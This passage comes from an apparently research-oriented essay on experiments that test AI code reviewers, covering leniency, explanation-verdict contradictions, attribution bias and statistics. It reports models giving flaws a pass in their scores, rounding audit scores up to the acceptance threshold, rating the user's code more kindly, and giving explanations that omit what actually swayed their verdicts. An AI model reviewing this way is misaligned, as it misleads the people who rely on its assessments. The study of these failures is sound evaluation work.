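- which other flaws the review alleges, and whether each is real, a matter of taste or false.

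The coders should not know which model wrote the review, who the prompt named as the author, or which version of the class the model saw. They should also code the flaws before seeing the score, because a 9 could make a complaint seem milder than it is.

The experimenter has to decide in advance what counts as naming the flaw. "This class can only ever use `CardPaymentService`" counts, even though it doesn't include the word "coupling". "This could be more modular" is too vague to count, because it would fit almost any class.

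The coders also need to read reviews of the base design. If an assistant complains of tight coupling in 40% of degraded classes and 38% of sound ones, it is repeating a stock complaint regardless of the design's quality.

Here is an imagined review of the variant that creates its own card service:

> This is a clean, readable class, and rejecting empty orders early is a good choice. You may want to add type hints. If `mark_paid` fails after the charge succeeds, the customer has paid but the order still looks unpaid. The class also creates its own `CardPaymentService`, which could make other payment methods harder to add. I'd give it 8/10, and it's ready to merge.

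| Part of the review | Code |
|---|---|
| Creates its own card service | Planted flaw, named but treated as minor |
| `mark_paid` may fail after the charge | Real flaw, present in both versions |
| Type hints | Matter of taste, applies to both versions |
| "8/10, ready to merge" | Favourable verdict |

There are four possible combinations of naming and verdict:

| | Favourable verdict | Unfavourable verdict |
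|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw named | Named but approved | Named and rejected |
| Planted flaw not named | Missed, or noticed and left out | Rejected for another reason |

The sample review is "named but approved", which suggests leniency. The assistant described the flaw correctly, so failure to notice it can't explain the score of 8. The approval could still be reasonable if the flaw hardly matters in that program, so the experimenter should compare how serious the assistant said it was with how serious the developers think it is. The base design's score matters too, because if it was 9.5, the flaw did lower the degraded variant's score.

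Now suppose the review had not mentioned the card service, complained about missing type hints and given the class 4 out of 10. A test that recorded only verdicts would count this as a success. But both versions of the class lack type hints, so the complaint is no evidence that the assistant noticed the planted flaw.

### Naming a flaw without marking it down

Models sometimes identify an error and then fail to penalise it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares models' marks for students' mathematics with those of experts, describes two cases in which the model named the student's key error but still gave too high a mark.

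*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports a clearer example, in which a model audited 23 research projects. The model flagged a planted flaw as critical in 22 of them but did not lower its score for that aspect as far as the scoring rules required. In 17 of the 23, it also rounded its overall average up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. The paper recommends having models list the problems and using a fixed rule to turn the list into a verdict. The evidence-first prompt for code smells used such a rule. The rule prevents a model from excusing a flaw in the final score, but the model could still describe a serious flaw as minor.

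### Verdicts that contradict their explanations

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen tested how asking a model for reasons affects its verdict. Their tasks came from three collections of short Python problems, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. The model saw one program at a time and judged, without running it, whether it met the requirement.

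They compared three prompts. One asked only for "yes" or "no", another also asked for a short explanation, and the longest asked for a verdict, an explanation and a repair. The table shows the share of correct programs in MBPP, the largest collection, that each model rejected.

| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
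| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Asking GPT-4o for an explanation cut the number of buggy MBPP programs it accepted from 19 to 0. When the prompt also asked for a repair, the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. The longer prompts mostly changed GPT-4o's threshold for accepting a program. On HumanEval, with the log-linear correction, *c* fell from −0.65 with the shortest prompt to −1.68 with the longest, and *d*′ fell from 2.55 to 2.13, so the model became much harsher and, if anything, slightly worse at telling correct programs from buggy ones.

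The longest prompt produced more false rejections than the shortest for every model in all three collections, but the effect is doubtful for Gemini. Jin and Chen published a second set of results for the longest prompt, as the baseline for a later experiment. In that set, Gemini rejected fewer correct programs in every collection than it had with the shortest prompt. Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval differed by 10 points between the two sets. Asking for an explanation without a repair raised false rejections in only 8 of the 15 combinations of model and collection.

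The wording of the longest prompt may have encouraged rejection, because it called for an explanation and a repair only if the answer was "no". Some rejections may also have been reasonable, because the requirements were short and a correct program might follow only one of several possible readings of them.

GPT-4o then checked whether each explanation supported the verdict, ignoring whether the verdict was right. The contradictions ran in opposite directions:

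- When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it rejected the program while describing it as correct in 93% of 61 cases.
- Gemini approved the program while describing a fault in 88% of 147 cases.
- Llama and Mistral mostly did the same as Gemini (73% of 98 cases and 72% of 158).
- Claude's contradictions were more evenly split.

Contradictions were uncommon, at about 2% of GPT-4o's responses and 5% of Gemini's if the counts cover both prompts that asked for explanations. Many other explanations were too unclear to support either verdict.

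Gemini's pattern looks like "named but approved", yet nothing in the prompts made criticism awkward. Both prompts required the verdict before the explanation, so the model may have detected the fault only while explaining an approval it had already written.

### Reasons before the verdict

Mahmud tested this possibility on the matched pairs of hardware modules. The standard prompt asked for a verdict followed by a short reason. In 15 responses, a model gave a verdict, worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. For example, Gemma 4 called a module correct, then found that the module computed the wrong logical function and called it buggy. When the reason came first, the final verdict was right in all 15 cases.

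A two-by-two test separated the effects of output order and an instruction to trace the module's behaviour step by step. It used three models that did not work through the problem in hidden reasoning before writing their answer. The table shows their accuracy on 228 modules.

| Model | Verdict first, no tracing | Verdict first, tracing | Reason first, no tracing | Reason first, tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
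| GPT-4.1 | 69.7% | 67.1% | 77.6% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.9% | 68.9% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.9% | 80.7% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Average | 73.5% | 72.2% | 81.4% | 86.7% |

Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 points even without the tracing instruction. Tracing after the verdict produced much longer answers but did not help. A language model writes its answer in order, so reasoning that comes after a verdict cannot change it.

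Only part of the gain comes from better judgement. When GPT-4.1 mini gave its reason first and traced the code, it rejected 18% of correct modules instead of 54%, but missed 14% of bugs instead of 3%. Its *d*′ rose only from 1.85 to 1.98, so almost all of the change was in its threshold for rejecting a module. Gemma's *d*′ rose from 2.10 to 2.81, so it got better at telling correct modules from buggy ones. Models that already reasoned at length changed little.

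The order of output may explain some of the contradictions that Jin and Chen found, but probably not the jump in GPT-4o's false rejections. In the hardware test, asking for more reasoning after the verdict lowered accuracy by only about 1 point on average. The request for a repair may have mattered more.

A design review should ask for the flaws before the score. Then, if the model names a flaw and still gives the class an 8, the score can't be explained by the model identifying the flaw only after scoring.

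### Right verdict, wrong reason

Mahmud's test also shows how often a correct rejection comes with a correct reason. The 12 models flagged buggy modules 1,309 times. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each explanation, with its author hidden, with the real defect, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled on their disagreements. They labelled 1,234 explanations (94%) as citing the real defect, 50 as making a false technical claim and 23 as too vague. Two explanations remained in dispute.

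| Reviewer | Buggy modules flagged, of 114 | Real defect cited | False claim | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 113 | 113 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 110 | 105 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 112 | 103 | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 47 | 12 | 23 |

In one case, the specification required every change of state to happen on a clock tick, but the module could reset at any time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both called the module buggy. Neither mentioned the reset, and both blamed a construct that the hardware language allows.

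Llama lowers the average considerably. Without it, 97% of the explanations cited the real defect. Of the buggy modules, Llama flagged 74% but correctly explained the defect in only 41%. It rejected 37 (55%) of the 67 modules whose defect it did not correctly explain. It also rejected 41% of the correct modules, so many of those 37 rejections probably had little to do with the bug. Llama's answers were also very short, so it may have correctly identified some of the defects it explained vaguely.

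A person checked the 50 explanations labelled as false claims and confirmed 48. The two main judges agreed on 93% of labels, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.54 because nearly all the explanations belonged in the same category. Each judge also rated explanations from its own company's models more favourably. Experimenters who use language models to label explanations should therefore choose models from several companies and have people check a sample of the labels.

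Jin and Chen found much lower agreement on causes. When their models correctly rejected a buggy program under the longest prompt, the explanation matched the recorded type of bug in 38–75% of cases, depending on the model and collection. It matched the recorded symptom in 91–100%, but this is less impressive because one of the symptoms was "incorrect output".

Strict categories probably lowered the match rate for causes. In one example, a program that should have counted digits until the number reached 0 stopped at 12 instead. The model correctly said that the loop stopped too early, but classified the cause as missing logic, while the official label was wrong value. Mahmud's judges accepted an explanation that correctly described at least part of the mechanism, which seems fairer for design reviews too.

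### What the explanations add on readability

Simões and Venson identified themes in the explanations given for the readability scores described earlier. Two researchers read some of the explanations, agreed on a list of themes and wrote keyword patterns to find each theme in the rest. The analysis covered 1,080 explanations for each version of the code.

| Theme in the explanations | Original code | Comments removed | Names replaced | Smells repaired |
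|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor names | 4 | 2 | 890 | 22 |
| Missing documentation or comments | 17 | 64 | 31 | 22 |
| Poor readability | 105 | 99 | 561 | 133 |
| Poor structure | 125 | 155 | 74 | 116 |

When vegetable and spice names replaced the originals, the models complained about them in about 82% of their explanations and gave much lower scores. This agreement between reasons and verdicts is good evidence that the models detected the change. When the researchers removed the comments, only 6% of explanations mentioned their absence as a flaw, and the scores hardly changed. The models may have noticed that the comments were gone but considered them unnecessary. The explanations don't show whether they did, because they had to be short and the models weren't asked to list every flaw.

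Even with the vegetable names, 111 explanations matched the keyword pattern for good names. Some of that praise may have been fair, because the researchers had left the class names unchanged. But keyword patterns can also misclassify a sentence, which is a reason to have people read a sample of the reviews.

### Invented flaws in sound code

A reviewer can also report flaws that do not exist. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) gives two examples from reviews of C++ code. In one, the model falsely warned of a memory leak on a line that builds an object in memory the program has already reserved, so the line allocates nothing that could leak. In the other, it suggested moving a simple repeated lookup into a separate function, which is a matter of taste. Putting both complaints in the same category would make the reviewer look either more or less accurate than it is.

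Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 false rejections. The most common, at 48%, was a claim that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would fail. Other reasons were an invented requirement (14%), an alleged error at a boundary, such as using "less than" where "at most" was needed (13%), and a misreading of the requirement (12%). Complaints about style were rare, but the prompt asked only whether the program met its requirement. A prompt about design would probably produce more.

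To correct this, they ran the original program and the model's proposed repair on the same tests. If both passed and behaved alike, the repair was unnecessary, so they automatically overturned the rejection. Across the five models, this cut false rejections on HumanEval from 55% to 16% on average. The same method would fail for design reviews, because a good refactoring also leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The experimenter can instead check whether the proposed rewrite removes the planted flaw, for example by passing the payment service in from outside.

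Even that check needs a comparison with the base design, because models rewrite good code too. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to refactor 230 well-structured Java files for readability, five times in a row. They did the same with copies that had meaningless names and comments, and with copies that had no comments.

| Starting version | Lines unchanged in the first round | Lines unchanged in the fifth round |
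|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 92% |
| Meaningless names and comments | 31% | 90% |
| No comments | 44% | 89% |

The model changed more than half the lines of the original files in the first round. It changed even more when the names were meaningless, so it did respond to the naming. But all three versions ended up with about six methods per file, up from about three. The model seems to push code toward one style, and may suggest changes to sound code simply because it is written in a different style.

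This doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 considered the originals bad, because its prompt was to refactor the code, with no option of leaving it alone. A fairer test would use the instruction "Change the code only if its design has a problem worth fixing" for both the base design and the degraded variant.

### Did the stated reason produce the verdict?

An assistant could name a real flaw but reject the class for some other reason. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two texts and explain why. Each text had an invented label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and the researchers swapped the labels between runs. Swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual answers and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing. In these tests, neither model's explanations mentioned the dates.

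Qwen3 235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations of the factual choices, but the dates still shifted those choices by 32 points. These models are old, and the prompt asked for only a brief reason, so a longer explanation might have mentioned the dates more often. But a code review could also fail to mention that "I wrote this class" affected its score.

This objection weakens any claim that the assistant rejected a class *because of* a flaw it named. But if an assistant names a planted flaw in most degraded variants and hardly ever in the matching base designs, it can still detect that flaw, whatever produced its score.

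In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) suggest testing the explanation as well as the verdict. They showed models the same pairs of summaries with no labels, true labels, swapped labels or irrelevant badges. Where the verdict stayed the same, they measured whether the explanation shifted to fit the label. It shifted less when the model had to write down its evidence before scoring and could not edit it afterwards. In a code review, the assistant might give the same score to the user and a stranger but mention the card service only to the stranger. Repeated reviews under the same attribution would show how often such omissions happen by chance.

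Varying the planted flaw tests the link between reason and verdict more directly. The experimenter makes four versions of `OrderProcessor`, with neither flaw, with each flaw alone and with both. Suppose two assistants each give the class with both flaws a 5 and complain only about the card service. Their scores for the other versions could show whether they mean it:

| Version | Assistant A | Assistant B |
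|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 | 8 |
| Creates its own card service | 5 | 8 |
| Formats invoices | 8 | 5 |
| Does both | 5 | 5 |

Assistant A's reason fits its scores, because only the card service lowers them. Assistant B also blames the card service, but only the invoice formatting affects its score. An assistant that gave a 5 to all three flawed versions would be harder to interpret. Either flaw alone would explain its score for the class with both, so removing the one it complained about would not raise the score.

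## How many designs does a test need, and how are the results analysed?

The experiment below tests one assistant on 130 base designs, each a newly written class. Every base design has three altered versions: one with a coupling flaw, one with a cohesion flaw, and a placebo variant.

| Part | What the assistant sees | Calls per base design | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ratings | All 4 versions, under 3 attributions (nobody named, a stranger, the user), twice each | 24 | 3,120 |
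| Forced choices | The base design beside each of the other 3 versions, in both orders, nobody named | 6 | 780 |
| Open reviews | The base design and both degraded variants, as a stranger's work and as the user's | 6 | 780 |
| Questions that name a flaw | A coupling question about the base design and the coupling variant, and a cohesion question about the base design and the cohesion variant | 4 | 520 |
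| Total | | 40 | 5,200 |

Each further request, such as one that adds "I worked hard on this" to the ratings, requires another 1,040 calls. The human work is probably more expensive. If five developers check every pair, they make 1,950 judgements. Some pairs will fail the check, so the experimenter should start with more than 130 classes.

Every call opens a new conversation, because a model's earlier verdicts affect its later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models yes-or-no questions such as "Is this code production-ready?", either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. In code review, the earlier verdicts changed a model's usual answer in 29% of cases, and across all the tasks five verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. Temkit describes the overall shift as a move towards "no", but by the published definition of the bias score, the models said "yes" more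 often on average, whether the earlier verdicts were mostly negative, mostly positive or balanced. Since even balanced histories shifted the answers, alternating good and bad designs within one conversation does not replace starting a new one.

The experimenter also writes down the main comparisons before making any calls. Here there are two:

- In forced choices between base designs and degraded variants, does the assistant pick the base design more than half the time?
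- Does the score gap between them change when the stated author is the user instead of a stranger?

Everything else is secondary. With this many versions and conditions, an experimenter who chose the main comparison afterwards could almost always find something striking.

### Why 130 base designs?

A test has 80% power if it would detect an effect of the assumed size four times in five. To distinguish a forced-choice accuracy of *p* from guessing at the 5% significance level, the approximate number of independent pairs is

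*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True accuracy | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 29 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of pairs needed when samples are small. With 29 pairs, an exact test requires 21 right answers, and an assistant with a true accuracy of 75% gets that many only 71% of the time. With 30 pairs, the requirement is still 21, and the power reaches 80%. A pair shown in both orders still counts as one pair, so the experimenter scores it 0, ½ or 1 and averages the scores across pairs.

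The comparison between authors needs far more designs. Suppose the flaw costs 1.25 points when a stranger is the author and 0.75 when the user is. The average gap is 1 point and the change in the gap is 0.5, which is the interaction between attribution and quality. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, then for one base design the average gap has a standard deviation of 1 point and the change has one of 2. The number of base designs needed is

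*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

This gives about 8 designs for the average gap and 126 for the change (the interaction), or 16 times as many. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives the same ratio for balanced data. An interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect and is plausibly half the size, so detecting it takes 4², or 16, times the sample. An experiment with just enough designs to detect the average gap would detect the interaction only about 11% of the time.

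A common shortcut, comparing the results of two separate significance tests, hides this problem. An experimenter finds a significant gap for the stranger's code (*p* = 0.03) but not for the user's (*p* = 0.14), and concludes that authorship changed the assistant's judgement. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this inference among the reasons so many underpowered interaction studies seem to work. The two gaps might be nearly equal, so the conclusion requires a test of the difference between them.

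### Why repeated answers don't replace designs

Suppose an experimenter shows an assistant 10 pairs, 50 times each, and it is always right on seven pairs and always wrong on three. The repeats add nothing, so the result is 7 right out of 10, which could easily be luck (*p* = 0.34). Treating the 500 answers as independent would give an accuracy of 70% with a margin of error of only 4 points, making the evidence of ability look overwhelming.

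Variants of one base design aren't independent either. A feature they share, such as the class's error handling, can make the assistant judge all four versions more harshly. The coupling and cohesion comparisons also share the same base design, so 130 classes with two flaws each don't give 260 independent pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a similar example from a benchmark with 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each problem gave 1.62.

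The loss depends on how alike the answers within a group are. With *m* answers per group and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the effective sample is roughly

total answers / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Temkit had 8,387 results from 63 test items, about 133 per item. The correlation was only 0.066, yet the effective sample was about 870.

Repeats do help a little, because they average out the noise in each score. Miller's sample-size formula shows how much. Suppose the true effect of authorship on the gap varies between base designs with a standard deviation of 1 point, which the earlier figure of 126 ignored. To detect an average change of 0.5 points:

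| Ratings of each version under each author | Base designs needed | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 628 |
| 2 | 95 | 760 |
| 10 | 44 | 1,760 |
| Unlimited | 32 | |

Calls are better used on new designs than on repeats, which make sense mainly because designs take human effort to create. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same on a general-knowledge benchmark, where asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that put new questions first. With 130 designs and two ratings, the experiment here could detect a change of about 0.43 points, which leaves some room for lost data.

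### McNemar's test: does a verdict change?

McNemar's test compares yes-or-no verdicts on the same designs under two conditions. Suppose a score of 6 or more counts as approval. Using only the first rating of each coupling variant, the experimenter might find this:

| | Approved as the user's | Rejected as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as a stranger's | 40 | 8 |
| Rejected as a stranger's | 22 | 60 |

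The test ignores the 100 classes that got the same verdict twice, because they don't show which author the assistant favours. If authorship made no difference, the other 30 should split about evenly, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would be 1.6%. The assistant therefore probably approves more flawed classes when the user is the author. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) calculates this probability exactly when fewer than 25 verdicts change and approximates it otherwise.

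The test assumes that the designs are independent, and pooling results across models can violate that assumption. Mahmud reports *p* < 0.001 for the finding that models miss more real hardware bugs than synthetic ones. The test pooled 504 comparisons from 12 models reviewing the same 42 designs, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value suggests. The finding itself is still believable, because ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than synthetic ones.

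### Resampling: would other classes give the same result?

Resampling by base design estimates how much a result depends on the particular classes in the test. A computer draws 130 base designs at random from the original 130, allowing repeats, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The sample includes all versions of each drawn design and the answers about them. The computer recalculates the result from this sample, repeats the whole process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The method works for almost any measure, including *d*′ and the accuracy of forced choices, but is less trustworthy with only a dozen or so base designs.

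*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports on a judge that got 4.7% of 1,800 yes-or-no decisions about science answers wrong. Resampling the 13 questions gave an interval of 2.6% to 6.9% for this error rate. Treating the decisions as independent would have given about 3.7% to 5.7%, less than half as wide.

The choice of analysis can determine whether an effect is statistically significant. In Temkit's content-moderation task, the effect of earlier verdicts had a corrected *p* below one in ten million in an ordinary test, but resampling the 21 items gave an interval that just included zero.

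### The mixed-effects model: what does each factor add?

A mixed-effects model estimates the effects of quality, attribution and their interaction together, while allowing each base design to differ from the average. For one kind of flaw, it is

score = (*β*₀ + *u*₀) + (*β*₁ + *u*₁)*Q* + (*β*₂ + *u*₂)*A* + (*β*₃ + *u*₃)*QA* + noise

As before, *Q* is 1 for the base design and 0 for the degraded variant. *A* is 1 if the stated author is the user and 0 if it is a stranger. Each *β* is an average over all base designs, and each *u* is one base design's departure from that average. The last two columns show the coefficients for the two imagined results in the discussion of authorship.

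| Coefficient | In words | Both scores rise | Only the degraded variant's score rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| *β*₀ | The degraded variant's average score as a stranger's work | 5 | 5 |
| *β*₁ (quality) | How many more points the base design gets when a stranger is the author | 3 | 3 |
| *β*₂ (attribution) | How many points the degraded variant gains when the user is the author | 1.5 | 2 |
| *β*₃ (interaction) | How many points the gap widens when the user is the author (a negative number means that it narrows) | 0 | −2 |

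*β*₂ is the effect of authorship on the degraded variant alone, though it is easy to misread as the average effect. The effect on the base design is *β*₂ + *β*₃, which is zero in the last column.

If no answers are missing, *β*₃ is the average change in the gap, and a *t*-test on the 130 changes gives practically the same result. The model is more useful when some answers are missing or when the experimenter wants to add terms, such as one for the wording of the request. For yes-or-no answers, the same right-hand side without the separate noise term predicts the log-odds of a "yes".

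Many published models include only *u*₀, which lets base designs differ in their general level but assumes that the flaw and the author's name have the same effect on every design. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding terms like *u*₁ when a condition varies within items, unless the software can't fit them. Leaving them out can make a result look too certain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared the correctness of human and AI reviews of scientific papers. When it compared the best human reviewers with GPT-5.2, a paired analysis gave *p* = 0.046 and a mixed model with only *u*₀ gave *p* < 0.001. The paper attributes the smaller *p*-value to the mixed model's greater statistical power, but the missing terms could explain part of the difference.

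The *u* terms also determine which questions the result applies to. *New Report*, released in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. A test of design judgement usually aims to measure accuracy on the population, so the statistical model treats the 130 classes as a sample.

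### Refusals and unusable answers

Missing answers are rarely random. In Zhu's experiment, 30 of the judge's 210 outputs were unusable, and all 30 concerned the same three questions. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 returned no text for six questions in one run, after three attempts at each. Failures can also depend on the condition. Temkit could not extract a verdict from 9.7% of answers in new conversations and 6.3% of answers that followed mostly negative histories.

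Sometimes the experimenter's own settings cause the problem. Anand found that some judges returned empty answers because the length limit left room for a score but not for the reasoning that came before it. Logging the model version, time, prompt and response identifier for each call makes such faults easier to find.

*The LALA Benchmark* scored blank answers as zero, which is reasonable when the model is taking an exam. In a design test the model is the rater, so a zero would look like a harsh rating. If the assistant failed more often on degraded variants, zeros would widen the score gap and make the assistant seem more sensitive to design quality than it is. A safer rule is to retry each failed call up to twice with the same prompt, record refusals separately from formatting errors, and treat any ratings still missing as missing in the main analysis.

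The experimenter then checks how much the missing answers could change the result. Suppose the assistant answers on 120 of 130 pairs and is right on 84, or 70%. Its accuracy over all 130 would be 65% if every missing answer were wrong and 72% if every one were right, so it beats guessing in both cases. Temkit's result was less secure, with an estimated effect of −0.17 standard deviations and worst cases ranging from −0.03 to −0.32.

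### Many comparisons and changing models

If there are no real effects, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Holm's correction reduces this risk to at most 5%. With two main comparisons, the smaller *p*-value must be below 2.5%, and the other can be judged against 5% only if the first passes.

The correction has to cover every comparison made, including any the experimenter leaves out of the write-up. Chandrahas applied it to a published ranking of nine models, which implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant, though a rough calculation suggests each would have passed an uncorrected test.

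Labelling secondary results as exploratory matters more than correcting them for multiple comparisons. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrected its main tests as one group and reported the others separately as exploratory. Different choices about data handling can also increase the number of results. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, compared 48 versions of its analysis, including some that filled in values for refusals instead of leaving them out.

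Hosted models can also change during an experiment while keeping the same name. Temkit notes that some Claude model names could not be tied to a dated version, so a later run might reach a different model. Mahmud sent all the queries within two days. The experimenter should do the same where possible, send the queries in random order, and repeat a small set of them at the start and the end. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model as a control. The difference between the start and the end matters only if it is larger than the difference between two such samples.

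### From small classes to whole systems

The intervals from these methods apply to other classes of the same kind, not to whole systems, and testing more small classes would not change that. Mahmud's hardware modules had 6 to 134 lines, and the longer ones had the most false rejections. In the coupling experiment by Saad and colleagues, adding unrelated classes more than halved the largest model's score.

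The experimenter can measure part of this loss by showing the same matched pair alone, then among ten related files, then inside a project that the assistant has to search. The flaw stays the same, so a smaller gap in scores must come from the surroundings. About 30 pairs would be enough to detect a forced-choice accuracy of 75% in each setting, but a modest drop between settings would take many more to detect.

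Some flaws, such as two modules that depend on each other, exist only in larger programs. Testing for them requires whole systems as base designs, so the independent unit is the system. The 294 cases in SmellBench come from only seven Python projects, so for a claim about projects in general, the effective sample size could be much closer to seven than to 294.
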